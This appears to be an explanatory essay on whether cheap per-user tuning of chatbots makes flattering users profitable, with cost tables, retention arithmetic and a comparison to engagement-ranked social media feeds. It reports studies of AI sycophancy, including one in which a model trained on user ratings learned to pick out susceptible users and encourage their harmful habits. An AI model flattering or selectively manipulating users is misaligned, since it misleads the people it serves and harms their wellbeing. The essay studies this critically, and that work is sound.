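# Cheap AI personalization and the commercial incentive to flatter users

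## How cheap tuning could make flattery pay

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that write text in reply to a user's message. Personalization means changing a system's output for one user based on what the company knows about them. It used to take staff time or a separate model for each customer. Now a company can keep a user profile, a stored summary that is included in the model's input and often built from past chats by a "memory" feature. It can also train an adapter, a small set of extra model weights for one user or task, and add it to a shared model. The marginal cost of personalization, the extra cost of fitting the system to one more user, has fallen to almost nothing.

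Does cheap personalization give companies a stronger reason to put users' approval ahead of accuracy or users' wellbeing? The worry is sycophancy, or flattery in everyday language, in which an AI system agrees with, praises or validates a user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) excludes politeness, warmth, genuine agreement and fitting empathy, and counts only support that compromises independent judgment. By that definition, an answer can be sycophantic without containing a false statement, for instance when it praises a business plan and leaves out the obvious flaw.

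Counting cases of flattery requires a stricter test than whether a reply validates the user, because validating a correct claim is helpful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore starts with reference notes on the facts behind each user's claim. Every model receives the same prewritten message, and a grader compares its reply with the notes and records yes or no for inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, choice or self-assessment that warrants correction or qualification.

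Personalization may make flattery more persuasive as well as more common. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) imagines a user who plans to put all their retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. A generic "That's a great idea" is easy to dismiss, but praise that cites the user's expertise in finance and their careful attention to markets in past conversations is harder to resist. The paper is conceptual and offers this as a proposition for others to test.

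Companies learn what users like from approval signals, which are records that a user liked an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers shown side by side. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how these records enter training. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and the company rates them using a mix of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the higher-rated ones. Part of the rating can come from a reward model, a second model that the company trains to predict which answers will score well. Before release, OpenAI also runs A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of the product and compare what they do.

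### One request for advice

Suppose someone tells a chatbot late one evening that their manager humiliated them in a meeting and they want to quit tomorrow, though they have no savings and no other job offer. They ask whether quitting is the right decision.

The chatbot could answer yes, you deserve better, or it could ask how many months of rent the user could cover and suggest waiting a week. The user would probably give the yes a thumbs-up, but it does poorly on accuracy because the chatbot has heard only one side of the dispute it is confidently judging. The effect on the user's wellbeing will only become clear over the following months, when the user is no longer rating the answer. Accuracy and wellbeing can also diverge, since a complete list of the user's own failings at work might be true but do them no good that night.

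Requests for personal guidance are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users asked for it in about 6% of sampled conversations. An automated grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of those conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they did not.

Two experiments measured the gaps more directly. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and compared the resulting personas. When a user repeatedly pushed wrong answers, the persona told to put accuracy first ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for a strongly sycophantic persona. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with the personas, they rated the accurate one 3.66 out of 5 for respect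 and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The study can't show whether people disliked the disagreement or how it was expressed, since the instructions changed both, and it measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Making the ordinary model more sycophantic than it already was did not significantly raise its ratings.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 participants for three weeks. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt better understood by it than those who talked to a neutral one, but were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). This difference in wellbeing is small, but it runs in the opposite direction from how much participants liked the chatbot.

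### What a returning user is worth

Users' approval affects a company's finances if it brings them back. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by messages sent, minutes spent or days active. Retention is the share of users or subscribers who stay over a period, and churn is the share who leave. Both affect lifetime value, the total margin a company expects from a customer before they leave.

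Let *m* be the monthly margin, the price less the cost of serving the user, and *r* the monthly retention, here the chance that this month's subscriber is still there next month. The company collects *m* in the first month, then *m* with probability *r*, then with probability *r*², and so on. Without discounting, the sum is

*m* + *mr* + *mr*² + *mr*³ + … = *m*/(1 − *r*)

If a customer brings in a monthly margin of *m* = $10 and the monthly retention rate is *r* = 0.90, the expected total margin from that customer is *m*/(1 − *r*) = $100, or ten months of margin. Small changes in retention change this total a lot, especially when retention is already high. Raising retention from 0.90 to 0.92 adds $25, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.82 adds less than $6.

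*Customer Lifetime Value*, a textbook chapter on marketing research, calls this the most widely used formula in subscription businesses and then lists four faults. The formula treats churn as constant, although long-standing customers leave less often. Its result grows without limit as churn nears zero. It also ignores discounting and customers who later buy more. These faults matter less for incentives than for valuation, because managers act on the number their dashboard shows.

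In an invented example, half of a chatbot's users like flattery and half dislike it. Without flattery, monthly retention is 0.90 in both halves. Flattery raises retention to 0.92 among users who like it and lowers retention to 0.80 among those who don't. The margin is $10 a month in every case.

| What the company does | Value of a user who likes flattery | Value of a user who dislikes it | Average |
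|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters nobody | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Flatters everyone | $125 | $50 | $87.50 |
| Flatters only those who like it | $125 | $100 | $112.50 |

A company with one default model for everyone loses $12.50 per user by flattering, so it doesn't. A company that can treat the halves differently gains $12.50 per user, before tuning costs. Targeted flattery therefore pays whenever tuning costs less than $12.50 per user over the whole time a user stays, or about $1.11 a month in this example. Staff time would exceed that almost at once, but the cost of a stored profile might not.

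The company also has to guess correctly whom to flatter. Flattering the wrong person costs $50 and failing to flatter the right one forgoes $25, so even with free tuning, more than two-thirds of its guesses must be right for the scheme to earn more than flattering no one. Discounting at 1% a month lowers the break-even cost from $12.50 to about $10.20, which doesn't materially change the conclusion.

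The result does depend on how strongly the second half of users objects. If flattery only cut their retention to 0.89, flattering everyone would be worth about $108 per user, and a company with a single default would flatter everyone. Cheap tuning would then reduce flattery, because the company could stop flattering the people who dislike it. So the effect of cheap tuning depends on how flattering the shared default was before. OpenAI has its own reason to move away from a single default. According to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and no single setting can capture every preference.

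There is some evidence for the example's even split. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots and choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one and the rest chose a neutral or a challenging one. But these choices are weak evidence of who would cancel a subscription, and the example depends on cancellations. Companies could find out with A/B tests. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), a list of open questions by three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, includes whether any company has tested how sycophantic behavior affects retention or conversion to paid accounts, and what it found.

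### Losing the people who complain

The averages also don't show that targeting removes a protection against flattery. Under a single default, the users who dislike flattery protect everyone, because the company can't afford to lose them. Once the company can flatter only the other users, those who dislike flattery have no reason to complain, and the others lose that protection.

Legal scholars know this mechanism from the fine print in contracts. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a minority of careful buyers is enough to make sellers offer decent terms to all. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen explain in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2009) that the argument works only while sellers cannot tell the careful buyers from the rest. They also tracked the browsing of 45,091 households and found that the careful minority can be tiny, as only one or two in every thousand software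 shoppers opened the license agreement.

Flattery is easier to notice than a license clause. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports on people who noticed it and then used the chatbot only for practical tasks. They are more like the customers Arbel and Shapira describe in *Consumer Activism* (2019), who don't read contracts but do complain to the manager, post reviews and sue. Such customers push a seller to serve everybody better, as long as the seller can't identify them in advance. Arbel and Shapira argue that sellers increasingly can, using data tools, and then cater to them personally. A chatbot company hardly needs these tools, because users identify themselves when they tell the assistant to stop flattering them.

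A model shared by all users can learn to target some of them without any separate tuning. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users brought personal problems to a therapist-like chatbot, and some rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from hints about their character and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. The experimenters had written gullibility into those users' descriptions. The result is therefore evidence that training can produce such behavior but doesn't show how often it happens in real products, though user profiles are full of similar hints.

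### Three conditions

For all this to add up to a commercial incentive at the expense of accuracy or wellbeing, three things have to be true:

1. Users return for approval more than for accuracy.
2. They cannot easily check accuracy.
3. The harm comes late, or falls on other people.

Some evidence suggests that approval brings people back. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to return to the model that gave them, and the paper concludes that developers have few incentives to curb the behavior. Stated willingness is weak evidence of what people will do, though. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) instead treats return visits as a sign that the product is useful, and says the company tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly for that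 reason. Both readings can be true of different users, but a retention figure can't separate them, since it counts someone who returns because the advice worked the same as someone who returns because it was pleasant. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) warns that where revenue depends on attention and retention, the developer has a reason to move users toward preferences that it can satisfy more easily.

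How easily users can check an AI's answer depends greatly on the task. A programmer finds out within seconds when code fails to run, and praise won't keep a programmer whose software keeps crashing. Someone who asks whether to quit their job can't try both choices and compare the results. People also check selectively. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) use a formal model to show that selective checking alone can make agreeing with users the better policy for a company, if users check surprising answers often enough relative to unsurprising ones.

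A user who is harmed soon after taking bad advice can connect the two and stop using the chatbot. But someone who quits a job with a chatbot's encouragement may run out of money three months later and blame the job market. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a partner, the harm may fall on the partner, who never used the chatbot. If that partner ends the relationship, the company doesn't lose a customer.

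Bar-Gill and Sunstein make a similar distinction in *Algorithmic Harm*, their 2025 book on algorithms in consumer markets. They expect algorithms to help consumers who have the information they need, and to harm those who lack it or focus on the short term. In a 2026 reply to critics, they attribute both the benefits and the harms largely to greater personalization.

Cheap tuning can serve accuracy just as well as flattery. A bookkeeper and a sixteen-year-old who ask how mortgage interest works need the same facts in different words, and a profile that records that a user takes blood thinners makes an answer about painkillers more accurate. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) stresses that models can personalize in many ways without sycophancy, and calls for methods that do more than mirror a user's preferences and values. Under the lifetime-value formula, a well-fitted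 explanation that lifts retention from 0.90 to 0.92 earns the same $25 as flattery does. But the company will find it harder to see that the explanation worked, because a thumbs-up arrives within seconds, while a user who has understood mortgage interest correctly may never send any signal.

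## What it costs to tune a model to one person

In the invented example, targeted flattery was profitable only if tuning cost less than about $1.11 per user a month. Storing what a company knows about a user costs a tiny fraction of that. Running the model on the stored information costs more, from a third of a cent to several dollars a month, depending on the model and the design.

*LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues at Google, 2026) sorts the costs by whether a company pays them once for all users, once for each user, or at every request. Only the per-user and per-request costs count towards the marginal cost of personalization.

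### From a page of text to a private model

The cheapest method is a user profile ("vegetarian, works night shifts, prefers short answers"), which doesn't change the model. A program pastes the profile into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each new message. Companies measure and bill text in tokens, which are word fragments. A 1,000-token profile is about 750 words and takes up roughly 4 kilobytes.

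Retrieval stores the past chats themselves. When a message arrives, a search program ranks the stored exchanges by how well they match it and pastes the best few into the prompt. This can recover a detail that a summary dropped, such as the name of a drug the user mentioned, but it fails when the search finds the wrong chats. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) kept up to 50 past exchanges per user, which took about 0.3 MB.

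A learned prefix replaces the pasted words with numbers. A model turns every token into a long list of numbers, and a training program can search directly for lists that push the output towards what one user would write, whether or not those lists correspond to any words. *Beyond Retrieval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each user eight lists of 4,096 numbers, or about 32,000 numbers in total, compared with about 4.2 million for an adapter. At two bytes per number, the prefix takes up 65 KB. These figures exclude a separate cache of the user's history, which takes up 0.8 MB for 100 past records and 8.2 MB for 1,000. For a user with 1,000 records, the prefix and cache together are about as big as the adapter.

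Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, and the usual kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves such a grid *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin grids, *B* and *A*. An input *x* then produces

*Wx* + *BAx*

instead of *Wx*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the pair holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Sixty-four such pairs make up the 4.2 million numbers of a typical adapter. Kim and Kim used a smaller model, and their adapter takes about 6.2 MB.

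In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 20.44 seconds to train an adapter for each user. They cut this to 0.57 seconds with a hypernetwork, a second network that takes in a user's profile and outputs a finished adapter. Training the hypernetwork took 27,167 seconds, or about seven and a half hours, and by their count the time saved made up for this after 1,450 users. At those speeds, a billion users would need 5.7 million hours of computing with individual training and 158,000 hours with the hypernetwork. A company would have to repeat part of that work whenever users' habits changed.

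The most expensive method is to train a separate model for each user. Augenstein and colleagues report that one small model built to run on a phone takes up 3.2 GB after heavy compression. That is about 500 times the size of Kim and Kim's adapter.

| Method | Storage per user | Work per user | Extra work per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | about 4 KB | writing a summary | processing about 1,000 tokens |
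| Retrieval from past chats | about 0.3 MB | saving the chats | a search, then processing the excerpts |
| Learned prefix | 65 KB, plus 0.8 to 8.2 MB of cached history | 1 to 28 seconds of training | about a millisecond |
| Adapter | 6.2 to 8.4 MB | 4 to 85 seconds of training, or 0.57 seconds with a hypernetwork | a few milliseconds |
| Separate model | 3.2 GB or more | a full training run | loading a whole model |

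The ranges for training time come mostly from Cao and colleagues, who timed both methods on users with 10 to 200 past records.

### How little of an adapter is personal

A company can shrink the per-user part further by putting more of the personalization into shared weights. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) trained separate adapters for many users. They found that 32 directions of change extracted from one group's adapters accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other people's adapters, compared with less than 1% for random directions. A company that trains an adapter for each user therefore pays to store much of the same information repeatedly.

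Their own design keeps a shared bank of 32 small adapters. The user's history selects a few of them, the current request sets their weights, and a code of eight numbers makes a final correction for that user. The code takes 16 bytes. For *N* users, the storage in bytes is

*S*(*N*) = 2 × (*P*<sub>shared</sub> + *N* × *P*<sub>user</sub>)

where the two *P*s count the shared and per-user numbers, at two bytes each. With few users, the big shared bank makes this design the more expensive one, but it overtakes ordinary private adapters at 17 users. At 1,024 users, Sui and colleagues project about 151 MB in total, against 18 GB and 22 GB for two earlier designs with larger per-user modules. Their count leaves out the underlying model and the users' histories, which the method also needs.

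### Storage for a billion users

Amazon's standard cloud storage costs $0.023 per gigabyte a month for the first 50 terabytes, $0.022 for the next 450 and $0.021 beyond that, according to a 2026 price guide by Jon Toor of the storage company Cloudian. Kim and Kim's adapter and history together take 6.5 MB per user, so for a billion users:

6.5 MB × 1,000,000,000 = 6.5 million GB, or about $137,000 a month

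That is about a seventieth of a cent per user. The eight-number code takes up about 16 GB for the same billion users, including the shared bank, and costs 37 cents a month. A fair comparison also includes 0.3 MB of history for each user, which raises the monthly bill to about $6,650. The difference between the two designs is very large in percentage terms but negligible for a company with a billion users.

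Storing even a private 3.2 GB model for every user would cost under seven cents per user a month, so storage was never the main objection to private models. They are expensive to train and run. A chip can answer many people at once with one shared model, but it would have to load each private model into its working memory. Adapters have a milder version of this problem, and the cloud price covers only file storage.

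### Paying for the profile at every message

A profile costs almost nothing to store, but the model has to process it again with each message. If a user sends ten messages a day, a 1,000-token profile adds 300,000 tokens a month. The table shows what those tokens cost at OpenAI's 2026 list rates for outside developers. Cached input is text that the servers have processed recently and can reuse.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price if cached | Profile cost per user a month | Cost if cached |
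|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.03 | $0.003 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $0.30 |

OpenAI's help pages list GPT-6 Sol as the model for the standard GPT-6 option in ChatGPT. The real cost probably falls between the two columns, since OpenAI charges extra to put text into the cache, and a user who writes once every few hours may benefit little from caching. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

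Even the lowest figure in the table is about twenty times the cost of storing an adapter, but only Astra without caching exceeds the $1.11 threshold. The length of the pasted text affects the cost more than anything else. If the company pasted in 20,000 tokens of old chats instead of a summary, the monthly cost on GPT-6 Sol would be $12, or $1.20 with perfect caching.

Long prompts also slow answers. In Tan and colleagues' tests, an answer took 32 milliseconds without personalization, 67 with a profile in the prompt, 462 with the user's full history in the prompt, and 36 with a trained adapter. The main economic argument for adapters is that the company pays for training up front and saves on every message afterwards, so they suit heavy users best.

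### Fixed costs

The shared model is by far the largest fixed cost, but a chatbot company pays for it whether or not it personalizes anything. The learned methods add smaller fixed costs. Cao and colleagues' design, for example, has about 205 million shared numbers, as many as 6,000 users' prefixes contain in total.

Building the shared parts also takes data from many people. Tan and colleagues found that the variety of users in the training data mattered more than their number. Classification scores for unfamiliar kinds of users rose from about 0.51 to 0.56 when the data came from 50 clusters of similar users instead of 10, while adding more users brought almost no gain. An established chatbot company already has varied user histories, which a new competitor would have to buy or gather. Cheap tuning for each additional user may therefore favor the companies that already have the most users.

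### What products use

The big consumer chatbots use the cheap methods. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all have memory features, and ChatGPT also lets people write standing instructions and choose a preset personality. Presets cost even less than profiles, because millions of people share a few presets and the company stores only each person's choice.

As far as the companies have disclosed, per-user prefixes and adapters are still research. Companies are clearly interested, since people working at Google, Microsoft, Samsung and Amazon wrote several of these papers. But the results come from public benchmarks, mostly with one or two hundred test users per task, and the tasks are ones such as writing a headline in a journalist's style. Per-user tuning may reach products first on phones. Android's built-in model already accepts adapters, and Augenstein and colleagues outline how a company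 could train their hypernetwork on data from real users' phones.

### Was cost the obstacle?

Cost was a barrier to private models, and still is. It was less clearly a barrier to short profiles. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged developers $30 per million input tokens, which would have put the 1,000-token profile at $9 a month. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model behind the free version of ChatGPT, cost $2 per million that same month, the same as GPT-6 Sol costs now. A company could have afforded profiles in 2023 if it had accepted a weaker model. The main change since then is how much the model can do with a profile.

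Useful data seems to be the harder constraint. Kim and Kim asked a model to write product reviews as particular customers would, and scored the results by their word overlap with the real reviews. The model scored 0.302 without personalization, 0.286 with a profile and 0.276 with retrieved reviews, so both cheap methods made the results worse. Old reviews of other products were often irrelevant. Selecting the data helped in a second task, writing research abstracts, where an adapter trained on the most informative 30% of new records scored 0.324, compared with 0.300 for one trained on all of them.

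Many users also have too little history to tune a model well. In *MTA*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested movie tagging on people with only ten past records each. A very small adapter trained on those records alone picked the right tag 29% of the time. Starting the training from a blend of similar users' adapters raised accuracy to 44%. Even with plenty of history, the gain from personalization can be modest. In Sui and colleagues' news-sorting task, the best personalized system reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for a model tuned to the task but not to the person.

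These benchmarks probably overstate how much data a model needs to flatter someone. Imitating a person's prose takes many examples, but how much they like praise is closer to a single variable, and every thumbs-up is evidence about it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot recognized susceptible users without a stored profile.

The evidence on trust is thinner, because these papers discuss privacy without measuring what users would accept. Cao and colleagues want companies to treat prefixes and cached histories as sensitive data, and want users to be able to inspect, change and delete them. With a written profile, a user can easily find and remove a line such as "responds well to praise". Nobody can read the same fact in 32,000 numbers, so moving from profiles to prefixes or adapters would make targeted flattery harder for users to detect.

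## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

Social media companies were personalizing their products for each user at almost no extra cost long before chatbots. Facebook's News Feed, the scrolling list of posts people see when they open the site, differs for every user, but the company runs the same prediction models on everyone's friends, groups and past likes. Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021) that people spent most of their Facebook time on this feed. Nearly all of the company's $86 billion in revenue in 2020 came from selling users' attention to advertisers.

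For each post it could show, a ranking system estimates the probability that this user will like it, share it or comment on it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

score = *w*<sub>like</sub> × *P*(like) + *w*<sub>share</sub> × *P*(share) + *w*<sub>comment</sub> × *P*(comment)

The feed shows the posts with the highest scores first. The invented example below uses the weights Facebook adopted in 2018 (1, 5 and 30) but leaves out Facebook's further adjustments for how close the two people are.

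| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a plain share | Chance of a long comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cousin's holiday photos | 30% | 2% | 2% | 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 1.00 |
| An insult to the user's political party | 5% | 5% | 6% | 0.05 + 0.25 + 1.80 = 2.10 |

The user is six times as likely to like the photos, but the system ranks the insult first because one furious reply counts as much as thirty likes. For another user, who rarely argues online and has only a 0.5% chance of commenting, the insult scores 0.45 and the photos rank first. The system therefore ranks provocative posts higher for the people who tend to respond to them, though nobody at the company has sorted users this way.

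### Facebook's 2018 change

The weights come from an overhaul that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced in January 2018. The company would promote "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive video watching, which research had linked to lower wellbeing. Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. According to internal memos that Hagey and Horwitz obtained, the company also made the change because likes, comments and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

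A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. According to a CNN story that the television station KEYT published in October 2021, the company set these values by comparing users who received a few more likes with users who received a few more comments, and predicting how many extra posts each kind of response would lead people to write. So a comment's thirty points reflected how well it kept people posting, not how much anyone enjoyed the exchange.

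The change worked by the company's own measures. Time on the site fell as predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. Facebook also surveyed its users repeatedly that summer, and many thought their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians adapted to the new weights. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while articles on animals and self-care had trouble reaching readers. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from half to 80%. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India. About fourteen months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found divisive topics and "angry" reactions prominent on Facebook. Nieman Lab,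 which reported the finding, cautioned that such posts might have risen regardless of the ranking.

Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes. One was to stop boosting posts that the system expected to travel down long chains of reshares. The company did this for political and health posts in spring 2020, after early tests showed that it reduced false content. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version but wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced the interactions metric. By September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

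Facebook disputed how much the ranking was to blame. A spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, and Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization. Neither reply addresses the narrower point in the memos, that Facebook knew of a fix and weighed it against engagement.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

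*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the ranked feed on Twitter, now X, departed from what its users wanted. At about the time of the study, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for two minutes. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten in the ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of the tweets in random order, without having seen the feeds first.

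Ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). They also expressed more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, but when the survey asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the ranked ones only slightly higher overall, by 0.06, and rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower.

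Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by these stated preferences. The new top ten was less angry and less partisan. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore do little to reduce flattery, since their considered answers also favored agreement. However, the pool was small and engagement ranking had selected half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents.

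### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics test the effect of removing the ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some consenting users a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that participants with the normal feed spent 73% more time each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, or about a fifth less time than the normal-feed group. Some of that time went to competitors, since *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that participants with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

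Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' political knowledge or affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party). Another experiment in the same project, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. Meta could not block the results. The project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

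These results don't contradict the Twitter audit. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after reading a tweet, while the Meta experiments measured general attitudes months later. A chronological feed is also a flawed comparison. On Facebook it reduced uncivil posts by 43% but raised content from untrustworthy sources by 69%. And everyone outside the experiment kept writing posts for the ranked feed.

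In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on opinions. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off, so turning a system off may reveal little about the effects it has already had. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't observe. Neither switch changed affective polarization or wellbeing.

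### Changing what the ranking favors

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes two other experiments, which kept a ranked feed but changed its contents. In one, a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic views further down X users' feeds. After a week, these users felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other, showing users more such posts made them 2.5 degrees colder. Neither change significantly affected time on X, reposts or likes, though a study of 1,256 people could have missed small effects.

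*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of five alternative rankings, with 9,386 people on three platforms for six months. The rankings made changes such as promoting posts likely to appeal to both parties or inserting reliable news. On average, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly with the rankings that added news or challenged political stereotypes.

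Ranking therefore has clear commercial value, but it is unclear how much of that value comes from its most harmful parts. Meta would lose a lot of its users' time if it abandoned ranking, while X might lose nothing by demoting hostile posts. If flattery in chatbots resembles those posts, companies could remove much of it at little commercial cost and keep personalization. However, the worse reported experiences suggest that users may not welcome the change.

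None of these field experiments isolates the effect of personalization. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer. In its controlled experiment, personalized ranking and a reward for engagement together increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content.

### Why engagement is hard to read

One defense of ranked feeds is that they give people what they choose. Fortune (2023) quotes David Lazer, who worked on the first four Meta papers, as saying that the algorithms make it easier for people to follow their own inclinations. But people can be inclined to do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants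 a refill, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

Their model splits a user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and treats the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. After each post, the impulsive self grabs another with probability *p*, whether or not the considered self wants to go on. The considered self finds the next post worthwhile with probability *q*, and once it has had enough it gains nothing more from that session. A worthwhile post has an average value of *v*, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. The expected session length and the user's expected net benefit are then

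posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user would endorse, and the second covers the overrun. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, a company might try two changes to its feed:

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More worthwhile | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
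| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |

An A/B test would show the same rise in average session length, from five posts to eight, for both changes. The company sees how many posts users view but not how much they benefit, so it can't tell the good change from the bad one, even if it wants its users to be happy. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions lengthen to ten posts, where the user's net benefit is zero. Beyond that, the considered self stops visiting, so the company would record its highest engagement just before the user quit.

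In this model the considered self decides whether to visit, so return visits give the company some information that session length doesn't. But they show only that the benefit is above zero, and the user would return to both eight-post feeds. The company needs other evidence, such as surveys, to tell the two feeds apart.

### From feeds to chatbots

Chatbot companies have the same trouble interpreting their data, and a long conversation may even mean that the assistant keeps getting the answer wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues' model also assumes that users can judge whether a visit will be worth their time, which flattery can undermine. People who overeat chips usually know it, but a user whose chatbot has praised a bad business plan may still think, on reflection, that the advice was good.

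The content that holds attention probably also differs between feeds and chatbots. The blog post *Outrage for groups, adoration for individuals* argues that outrage works in crowds but drives people away in a private conversation, where praise works better. It is an opinion piece without data, but its argument fits the way each product gets its content. A feed can only select from what other people have posted, which rarely includes praise for a particular user's business plan, while a chatbot can write that praise on the spot. Facebook's new weights also took effect partly because publishers and political parties learned to write angrier posts, whereas a chatbot company can produce flattery directly by rewarding it in training. Facebook can demote angry posts but can't rewrite them, while a chatbot company can remove the flattery by retraining its model.

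More scrolling gives Facebook more attention to sell to advertisers. Each extra message to a chatbot adds to the company's computing bill and brings in no more revenue under a flat subscription, though advertising in chatbots changes that.

The findings on polarization apply least to AI flattery. Attitudes towards a political party form over years through news, family and friends, so three months of a different feed may barely change them, whereas a single conversation can determine whether someone quits a job.

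## Companion apps trained to keep people talking

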